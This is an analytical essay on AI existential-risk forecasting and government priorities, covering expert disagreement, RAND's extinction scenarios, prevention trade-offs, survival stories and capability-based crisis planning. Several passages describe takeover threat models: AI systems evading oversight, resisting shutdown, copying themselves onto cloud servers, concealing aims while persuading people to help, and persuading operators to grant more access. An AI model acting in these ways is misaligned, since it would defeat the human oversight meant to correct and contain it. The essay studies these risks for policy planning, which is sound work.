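The forecasters in the 2022 tournament might have disagreed only because they hadn't talked long enough. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to work on the question for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

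| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
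| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups initially differed by a factor of 250. This gap doesn't show how common either view is, because the organisers chose the groups for their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

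Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the gap. The dispute was also not mainly about the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

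The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. In effect, each group had chosen a reference class, and that choice strongly influenced its answer, as we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, who wanted demonstrations.

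The definition of catastrophe also matters. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy or population very low for at least a million years, so it would not have counted a world of eight billion comfortable people who had permanently lost control. The groups came much closer to agreeing on the broader question in the last row, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being.

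*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morality, so evidence could in principle bring them together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it.

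A government might not have to wait for agreement on the size of the risk. One of the sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That reply works only for measures that a 1% risk would justify, and it doesn't help with a measure that would be justified at 25% but not at 0.1%.

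### The mere-possibility argument

Even if the probabilities are so doubtful, an argument that leaves them out faces the objection that almost any action could possibly lead to disaster, and so could its opposite. Arguing that extinction would be bad enough for the bare possibility to require action is an example of what the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls a *mere-possibility argument*.

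In one invented scenario, a government allows a company to train a very capable model, which escapes its controls and kills everyone. In another, the government forbids the training, and ten years later a new disease kills everyone because nobody has the model that would have found a treatment. Both scenarios are logically and physically possible, so if a bare possibility of extinction were enough to require action, the government would have to both forbid the training and allow it.

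Pointing to the size of the loss doesn't help, because it is the same in both stories. Suppose the ban lowers the chance of extinction by an escaped AI by a, and raises the chance of extinction by disease by b. If L is the loss, the ban reduces the expected loss when

a × L > b × L

L cancels, however large it is, so leaving aside the model's other benefits and harms, the ban is better only if a is greater than b. Someone who favours the ban therefore needs a reason to think a is greater. They could point out that human societies have survived every plague so far, and that AI models have already got past controls meant to contain them. Unlike the bare possibility of either story, these facts are reasons to think a is greater, though they may not produce a precise figure for a or b.

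People discussing a possible danger sometimes forget that it depends on a condition. A writer says that if a machine could do a certain thing, society would face a certain danger, and after a few pages about the danger, people are treating the machine as if it already existed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) borrow a criticism of this from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who calls it a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

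### Four tests

The objection suggests what a scenario should offer before a government spends much on it:

1. a stated mechanism, with a cause for each step
2. consistency with known physical limits
3. intermediate events that people could observe before the catastrophe
4. no equally well-supported scenario that calls for the opposite action

The mechanism should include whatever the AI system would need from the rest of the world. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed these needs. The papers mostly treated AI as a separate agent that simply becomes more capable, with little about chips, data centres, investors or politics. Several gave precise-looking probabilities, which the reviewers think make speculation seem objective. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the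 conditions it would require.

This is a fair criticism of the journals, but less so of the best-known scenarios. The reviewers searched two academic databases in September 2024, before *AI 2027* appeared, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. *AI 2027* includes rival governments, a stolen model and robot factories. Readers can question each of these details, which is an advantage over a paper that leaves them out.

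Physical limits rule out fewer scenarios than one might expect, as the next example shows, but they can eliminate a particular route.

The abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control can be partly observed in advance. Axios lists long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test for these abilities one at a time. Axios also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes other indicators, taken from mathematical models of animal populations and ecosystems.

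Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how an observation could change an estimate of risk. A sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing a warning sign by 2030. If the sign appears, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The weighted average is still about 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41), as it should be, because someone who expects their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

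A real danger might give no warning and so fail the test of observable events. A scenario that fails the test is hard to investigate and plan around, but it isn't necessarily improbable.

How strictly to apply the tests depends on the measure. A rule requiring companies to report break-ins by their models needs much less support than one that shuts the companies down.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

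Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led a team that tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. Their hypothesis, he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors would not count as extinction.

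Vermeer's team looked first at nuclear war. CNN's article in Scripps News repeats the common belief that nuclear weapons could end all human life, and Heidy Khlaaf replies there that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. The team assumed that an AI had access to the weapons and still did not find that it could cause extinction. The world's more than 12,000 warheads are too few to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI system chose its targets to cause extinction, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that such a war would be cataclysmic but that some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

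Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a deliberate attack might do worse than any natural plague. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction and could not rule it out, according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

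The third case was climate change. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary warming, even if AI accelerated it, would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but adds that AI's role is unclear.

The team concluded that in every case an AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while concealing what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

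By the four tests, the nuclear scenario fails as a route to extinction because of physical limits, but it remains a serious route to a lesser catastrophe. The other two scenarios are within those limits and have intermediate steps that inspectors could look for, but the argument that a capable AI system could gain the necessary physical control is still weak.

The wording of the hypothesis makes the overall result hard to state. One good counterexample would refute it, so it is more testable than most claims in this debate. But the word "conclusively" sets a high bar for a counterexample, and a scenario that the team merely could not rule out does not refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis could therefore survive even if AI posed a substantial risk. Examining three methods also could not show that no others exist.

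The Existential Risk Observatory made that complaint in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its more interesting criticism is that conquerors rarely take control by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI system that had gained control in a comparable way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

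The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, so the example doesn't show that an AI system could make anyone surrender. It does show that the RAND analysis assumes people can still resist when the attack begins. An attacker has to hide only while people can stop it, and outliving its human maintainers is difficult only if it hasn't had time to replace them. Two of the four requirements therefore become much easier to meet after humanity has lost control. The attacker also might not need to aim at extinction, because people who could no longer object might die as a side effect of something else. Vermeer's findings are useful evidence about an attack on a world that can still defend itself, but little evidence about the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the systems take over the economy before the killing starts.

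Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, which he says would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI. But someone can value the benefits highly and still think the risk outweighs them. Whether it does depends on probabilities, and his team was sceptical of forecasts of them and set out to answer a different question. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and research on AI safety, all of which he thinks would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened extinction.

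### Methods that nobody can foresee

Soares would not accept the RAND list as a test of his view. He told CNN that he is worried about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, not one that takes existing weapons.

A weaker player can sometimes predict the result of a contest without predicting the moves. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster should expect to lose, even without knowing how. So our inability to describe how an AI system would defeat humanity doesn't by itself show that it couldn't. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, in which both sides started with the same pieces. No such record exists for superintelligence against humanity, and the AI might start with very few resources. It would also still be bound by physical limits, as a grandmaster is bound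 by the rules of chess.

Scripps News reported that Khlaaf demands falsifiability to separate science from religious argument, and much of the extinction debate does poorly by that standard. Refuting one particular way that AI could kill everyone doesn't refute the claim that some AI system could find some way to do it. Hubinger's figure, a risk somewhat above 10%, is also difficult to refute, because humanity's survival over the next ten years would be consistent with it and nobody could confirm it after an extinction. The only decisive evidence against the opposite claim, that AI can't cause extinction, would come too late to use.

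People can test some of the assumptions behind both claims, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them for this reason. Soares assumes that more capable systems find methods that people did not foresee. A company could ask security specialists to list every way they think a model might escape from a test, then count how often models escape by a route that isn't on the list. His assumption would gain support if the share of unlisted routes grew as the models improved, and lose support if the lists still covered nearly everything. Even if the assumption held for software, where a model can try thousands of routes in an afternoon, it might fail in a biology laboratory, where a model could make far fewer attempts.

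## Turning scenarios into priorities for prevention

Several scenarios may pass the four tests, and no government can pay for everything that might help against them. Officials should rank measures by how much each lowers the risk for its cost, rather than start with the scenario that seems most likely or most frightening. A cheap fix may exist for an unlikely disaster even when nobody knows how to prevent a likely one.

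### A worked example

In this invented example, scenarios A, B and C would be equally bad, at most one can happen, and their probabilities are 4%, 2% and 1%. The government can afford only one of three measures, which all cost the same. The *A measure* halves the probability of A, the *broad measure* cuts all three probabilities by 30%, and the *C measure* cuts the probability of C by 90%. The table shows how many percentage points each measure takes off the total risk, first with these probabilities and then for a reader who thinks the probability of A is only 1%.

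| Measure | If A is 4% | If A is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A measure | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Broad measure | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| C measure | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The broad measure reduces total risk the most both times, although the A and C measures each do more against their own scenario. If the probability of A is a%, the A measure cuts total risk by 0.5a percentage points and the broad measure cuts it by 0.3(a + 3). These are equal when a is 4.5, so the A measure does better than the broad one only if the probability of A is above 4.5%.

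Two advisers who put the probability of A at 0.5% and 4% differ by a factor of eight, but they should still recommend the same measure. Their disagreement is worth settling only if the probability might be well above 4.5%. If it were 10%, for example, a government that chose the broad measure would give up 1.1 points.

In September people argued over Hubinger's 10%, but the assumption that the broad measure cuts the probabilities by 30% deserves at least as much argument. A government choosing between safeguards also needs to know how well each one works. If A's probability is 4%, the broad measure no longer ranks first when it cuts the probabilities by less than about 28.6%.

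A *robust measure* does well across many scenarios and many assignments of probability. The broad measure is robust because it ranks first for any value of A up to 4.5%. But helping a little in every scenario isn't enough. If the broad measure cut each probability by only 10%, it would reduce risk by 0.7 points with A at 4% and rank last.

Costs can also change the order. If the C measure cost a third as much as the others, it would save the most per pound, and the government should buy it first even though C is the least likely scenario. It could then spend the remaining money on something else, but the savings from two measures don't simply add up. The A measure and the broad measure together save 3.5 points instead of 4.1, because once the A measure has halved A, the broad measure has less left to cut.

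Adding up the risks is correct here because the scenarios exclude one another. If several disasters could each happen independently, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths give an example in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% (0.09 × 0.4) instead of 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8). In their experiments with 2,072 participants, people spread money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The paper suggests showing officials whole packages of measures, each with its effect on the total risk, instead of one measure at a time.

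This matters less when the risks are small. In an online discussion, Elga calculated that for two risks with survival chances of 90% and 99%, the same small increase in the chance of survival is worth only 10% more when applied to the more dangerous one. For risks of a few per cent, officials can add up the reductions in risk with little error.

### Is effort worth most when the outcome is open?

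Some people who work on AI risk reason from how likely catastrophe already is. They use the *log-odds* of a probability p, which is log(p/(1−p)). On this scale equal steps change p a great deal near 50% and very little near 0 or 1. Suppose a given amount of effort always lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same small amount, d. The probability then falls by roughly

d × p(1−p)

With natural logarithms and d = 0.1, the results are:

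| Probability of catastrophe | p(1−p) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

The same effort does about 25 times as much good when the probability of catastrophe is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. If this is right, a government that faces several risks should favour those whose outcomes are still uncertain, and it should act on each before the outcome is nearly settled.

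The scale also helps people with very different p(doom) estimates compare how much a safety measure helps. Suppose a new way of checking AI models halves the odds of catastrophe. Someone who started at 20% moves to about 11%, and someone who started at 99% moves to about 98%. Their estimates fall by different amounts, about nine percentage points and one, but they can agree that the method halved the odds.

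Effort may not shift log-odds by a fixed amount. It would if safety research had to pass some unknown standard to succeed, and people's uncertainty about that standard followed a bell-shaped curve called the logistic. A different curve would give a different rule. Howes (2020) points out in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that statisticians mostly use log-odds because they are mathematically convenient, and that other functions would also stretch probabilities near 0 and 1.

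The worked example assumed instead that a measure removes a fixed share of the risk. A measure that removes 30% of the risk lowers it by 0.3 percentage points if it starts at 1%, by 15 points at 50%, and by 29.7 points at 99%, so it does the most good when catastrophe is almost certain. For risks below about 10%, the two assumptions lead to similar priorities because the gain under both grows roughly in proportion to the initial risk. They lead to conflicting priorities for someone who puts the risk at 99%, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to judge which assumption is more accurate.

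Even on the log-odds assumption, effort can still be worthwhile for the pessimist. Lowering the risk from 99% to 50% takes a log-odds shift of about 4.6. The first half of that shift lowers the risk by 8 points, to about 91%, and the second half lowers it by another 41. Someone who judged small measures one at a time at 99% might reject them all, although together they would greatly reduce the risk.

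Howes also points out that the probability might describe a yearly risk instead of a single event. For a single event, lowering the risk from 50% to 25% is better than lowering it from 1% to 0.5%. But if extinction has a constant chance p of happening each year, humanity can expect to last 1/p years, and permanently halving p adds another 1/p. That is 2 extra years if p is 50% and 100 extra years if it is 1%. He isn't sure that this model is right either. According to the forum post *Existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reducing the risk is worthwhile whether it is high or low. If it is low, reducing it protects a more valuable future, and if it is high, the work is probably neglected, so extra effort achieves more. The post suggests that this holds only in some cases.

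### Different reasons for survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the outcome people want and ask how humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years. They describe four main ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
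- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Each story leads to different priorities. Someone who expects a technical plateau can focus on smaller harms than extinction, such as misinformation. Someone who relies on alignment should fund research into AI goals. Cappelen and colleagues think this person might also want to give AI systems rights, so the systems have less reason to fight people, and to expand the space industry, so both sides have less to fight over. Someone who believes in oversight has reason to invest in monitoring and accident prevention.

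Preventing accidents could make cultural plateau less likely, because a serious accident may persuade people to accept a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to intervene, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They propose *accident leveraging*, working to make a ban more likely after an accident or a near miss. They add that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to favor holding companies liable after an accident over licensing AI systems before release, because licensing prevents more accidents.

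They accept that preventing a particular accident can still be right, because the accident does direct harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. The case for prevention is stronger than that, because a government that let an accident happen would accept a definite harm in exchange for a political reaction it couldn't predict, and frightened governments might race to control the technology themselves. Learning from past accidents doesn't require allowing another one. After the Hugging Face break-in, people could ask which control failed if they believed in oversight, or which law the incident might help to pass if they believed in cultural plateau.

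Cappelen and colleagues also use the stories to calculate p(doom). Humanity is destroyed only if all four kinds of protection fail, so they multiply the four probabilities of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier protections have failed. An "alignment fan" who gives the four stories, in the order above, success rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A "cultural plateau fan" with rates of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% gets 47.9%. The results are very sensitive to the inputs. If all four rates are 90%, p(doom) is 0.01%, and if they are all 10%, it is 66%.

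The method is more useful for comparing measures. Suppose the same money could raise any one success rate by ten percentage points. This is how far p(doom) would fall, in points:

| Success rate raised by ten points | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Cultural plateau | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Alignment | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Oversight | 3.6 | 5.3 |

Each fan does best by strengthening the protection they already trust most. Elga and colleagues advise the opposite, working on the risk humanity is least likely to survive, because in their problem a single failure is fatal, whereas here a single success is enough. If the money instead halved one protection's chance of failing, p(doom) would halve whichever of the four was chosen, as Howes notes about a similar model. The costs would still differ, and a government can't buy a technical plateau at all, since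 it has no influence over the scientific barriers.

### Planning for several futures at once

Someone unsure which survival story to believe could look for a strategy that suits several of them. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends *scenario planning*, which means testing a strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Planners build these futures from *strategic parameters*, features of the world that affect which strategies would work, such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Within each future, they consider routes to an existential catastrophe (*threat models*) and routes to avoiding one (*theories of victory*).

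Three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty give only nine futures, few enough for planners to consider each one. But the number grows quickly with more parameters. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews, on European competition law, had 486 possible combinations and examined the parameters separately instead. This approach misses cases where one parameter changes the effect of another. For example, an early arrival might be welcome if alignment is easy but disastrous if it is hard. Another study had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. It surveyed experts and used software to find four scenarios that fitted clusters of their forecasts, so the scenarios' value as a guide to the future depends on how accurate those forecasts were.

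Convergence Analysis uses an example from Anthropic, which has described what it would do if making AI safe turned out to be easy, hard or impossible. The company wants better techniques for making systems safe and better tests of how safe they are. If safety is easy, testing will confirm that the techniques worked; if it is hard, testing will be essential for keeping the risk low; and if it is impossible, testing may be the only way to convince others of that. By this account, safety testing is a robust measure because it is useful in all three scenarios. However, Anthropic is describing its own research, and a test helps in the worst case only if someone is prepared to stop when a system fails it.

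A theory of victory also has to last. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a policy that holds the risk of existential catastrophe at 1% a year, which would still mean a risk of about 63% over a century. The group suggests that planners may have to start with a more achievable policy to gain time, then look for one that keeps lowering the risk.

The British government already uses scenarios in this way. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set first developed in 2023. For the original set, officials named five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition has six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, effects on jobs, and global cooperation. Its five scenarios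 range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

The office says the scenarios are not predictions, and it doesn't estimate how likely they are. It leaves out any action by the UK government so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. It suggests they ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" Suppose a department proposes strict rules for the few companies with the most advanced models. In the Take-Off scenario, the rules would at least apply to the most dangerous systems. In the Open Frontier scenario, where progress slows but security measures struggle to contain the harm from widely available models, the rules would miss much of the problem.

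*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives two endings to each of its five scenarios. In one ending of its Plateau scenario, freely available models bring cheap and useful AI to many people. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from such a model, and smaller companies and local governments suffer a wave of attacks. CFG concludes that open models need strong defences around them. Better cybersecurity would help in both endings, whereas a ban on open models would lose the benefits of the first.

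Often no policy does well in every scenario. If a department's plan works in three of the five British scenarios and fails in the other two, the department can't decide whether to adopt it without some idea of how likely those two are. Convergence Analysis accepts this, and thinks scenario planning can help by showing which questions forecasters should answer. In the worked example, the government only needs to know whether the probability of A is above 4.5%.

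### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to turn scenarios into priorities without using probabilities. They borrow the method from defence and disaster planning, where officials list what a government must be able to do and then check whether it can.

They begin with four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For biological threats, the features are whether someone intends the outcome, whether the AI's users are authorised to use it for that purpose, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread. If several scenarios fit a combination, they choose a more severe one. They aim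 to cover very different crises rather than the most likely ones.

The scheme lists 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing (the action) an AI model in deployment (the target). For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: does the crisis create a need for it, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? The rater also scores the capability out of three on how well it works and out of three on how much harm using it would do. A government then chooses a decision rule and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

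| Decision rule | A capability counts if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing rule in an existential scenario |

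In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost every rule. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on both before agreeing on probabilities or how much risk to accept. Coordination seems useful in almost every scenario but rarely enough to end a crisis. The decisive-only rule ranked the capabilities differently. Mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems did so in 32%, the highest share.

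Governments could seldom improvise the capabilities they needed, particularly in loss-of-control crises. Some of those crises required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with 11 might still fail. Responses to biological and cyber threats relied more on what existing agencies could already do. As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

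The evidence is thin. Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves, nobody rated a capability more than twice, and they say they consider the particular ranking tentative. A full study with several raters would take thousands of judgements.

Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. Counting scenarios can also favor weak measures. In the worked example, a measure that cut all three probabilities by 10% would save 0.7 points, while the C measure would save 0.9. But if raters decided that a 10% cut helps "partly", the weaker measure would count in three scenarios and the C measure in only one. Mengesha and colleagues say their method gives an order of priority, not a way for a government to divide its money.

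### Preparing for the wrong story

Catastrophe scenarios are often criticized for showing what could happen without helping officials decide what to do. Mengesha and colleagues think existing scenarios go unused because nothing translates them into what governments must be able to do. They also show that a scenario needs little detail to be useful. For example, if an unreleased AI model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the computers down. They can answer these questions today without knowing how likely the event is. They need some idea of its likelihood only when they decide how much to spend on closing the gaps they find.

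A more serious danger is that officials prepare only for the scenarios they were given. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. This skewed the list of capabilities based on them, and the scenarios kept shaping that list long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues respond by stating in advance how their scenarios must differ and recommending that governments revise the set when agreed warning signs appear. As a simple check, a planner could also choose measures using half the scenarios and then test them against the other half.

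Some preventive measures depend little on which scenario occurs. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend controlling where people use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a system that checks a company's accounts needs to read them but doesn't need to make payments. Denying it permission to make payments gives the company some protection whether the system is misaligned, has an ordinary fault or is following a criminal's instructions. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the probability of any of these. But they warn that advanced systems might persuade people to grant more access, and companies will want to grant it anyway because it makes the systems more useful.

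### Extinction or lesser catastrophes

In the worked example, the three scenarios were equally bad. Now suppose that A and B would each kill 800 million people and C would kill all 8 billion. With the original probabilities, the A measure prevents 16 million expected deaths, the broad measure 38 million and the C measure 72 million, so the C measure moves from last to first. It ranks first whenever C is more than three times as bad as the others, and for anyone who also counts the generations who would never be born, extinction is far more than three times as bad.

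The ranking now depends on the probability of C. With these death tolls, the C measure leads if that probability is above 0.3%, the broad measure leads between about 0.07% and 0.3%, and the A measure leads below that. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate small probabilities of unprecedented events. A government that concentrates on extinction therefore bases its choices on the least reliable numbers.

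Prevention might not often require choosing between existential scenarios and lesser catastrophes. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes short of extinction. The other four were ways to contain computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Preparing for existential scenarios as well would therefore add only four fairly concrete capabilities, although this result rests on just seven existential scenarios. Several of Vermeer's recommendations, such as better pandemic surveillance, would also help against both kinds of catastrophe.

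The model that Howes discusses, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, helps show where the two aims differ. To cause extinction, a disaster has to start, grow very large and then kill the remaining survivors. *Prevention* targets the first stage and *response* targets the second, so both also reduce lesser catastrophes. *Resilience* targets the last stage. For example, a remote shelter that could keep a few thousand people alive would barely reduce a pandemic's death toll, but it might save the species from extinction.

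Lesser catastrophes can also change the risk of extinction. Convergence Analysis points out that AI-driven misinformation might leave a society less able to deal with a later threat, while an accident might serve as a warning that improves the response. A government that focused only on extinction could miss both effects.

Priorities also depend on how the outcome is defined, especially for gradual loss of control. Stix and colleagues reserve their most severe category for human extinction and leave disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Cappelen and colleagues say humanity fails to survive if people lose their personal autonomy, but not if AI systems hold political power and leave people free in their private lives. Mengesha and colleagues prefer scenarios with a clear trigger or a tangible harm. In one of their power-concentration scenarios, "Winning the AGI Race",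 none of the 13 capabilities on their list proved indispensable, and they suggest that the list may be incomplete or that the problem isn't an acute crisis. A rule that ensured ministries could overrule their AI systems might score badly under all three approaches, even if gradual loss of control were the most likely route to permanent disempowerment.

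## Warnings that change what they foretell

If a government pays for safeguards because of a scenario and no catastrophe comes, critics may call the scenario a false alarm. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this could be very unfair. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage that Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Jonas added that being wrong may be to the alarmists' credit.

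When people act on a prediction, they can make it fail (a *self-defeating prophecy*) or come true (a *self-fulfilling prophecy*). A warning about AI could have both effects if it persuades one government to regulate AI and another to develop it faster.

### When nothing happens

Jonas shows that the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove the warning wrong. It doesn't prove the warning right either, since anyone who has raised a false alarm can use the same defence.

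The year 2000 computer problem arose because many older programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Specialists warned of failures in banking, electricity and air traffic control, and governments and companies spent years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. Some people credited the programmers, while others decided the problem had never been serious.

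The quiet day was weak evidence for either view. Suppose someone had thought the danger was equally likely to be real or a false alarm, and that the repairs had a 90% chance of working if it was real. After a quiet day, the probability that the danger had been real is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47%, slightly below the original 50%. A quiet day is stronger evidence of a false alarm in a place where nobody made repairs. If a real danger would have left only a 10% chance of a quiet day there, the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9%.

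The useful evidence therefore comes from those who did much less about the warning than the big spenders, including some countries and many small businesses. Few of them had serious trouble, which counts against the direst predictions. This isn't decisive, because many of them depended less on computers, used software that its makers had already repaired, or could fix small faults as they appeared. In a more direct test, repair teams copied unrepaired programs, set their clocks to 2000 and found real faults. The repairs probably prevented a good deal of disruption, but a general breakdown was probably never as likely as many people feared.

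Ozone depletion is an easier case to judge. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Scientists had measured severe losses over Antarctica before governments agreed in a 1987 treaty to phase the gases out, so there is direct evidence of the harm. They also found chlorine compounds where the ozone was disappearing. After production fell, the chlorine declined and the ozone layer slowly began to recover. To estimate the treaty's effect, researchers can run the same model of the atmosphere with and without it, then check the run that includes the treaty against measurements.

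People who warn about AI could prepare evidence of this kind in advance. A company that adds a safeguard can keep testing an isolated copy of the model without it and count how often the copy does what the safeguard is meant to prevent. This works only for the early steps of a scenario, because nobody can run the same comparison on a whole civilisation. Whoever issues a warning can also state beforehand which measures would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, because otherwise even a trivial measure could get the credit later.

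The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that people act as if surviving so far means the warnings about AI were overblown, as they do with nuclear war. That inference is even weaker for AI than it was for the Y2K bug on 1 January 2000, because most warnings of extinction from AI concern systems that nobody has built.

### Dupuy's fixed future

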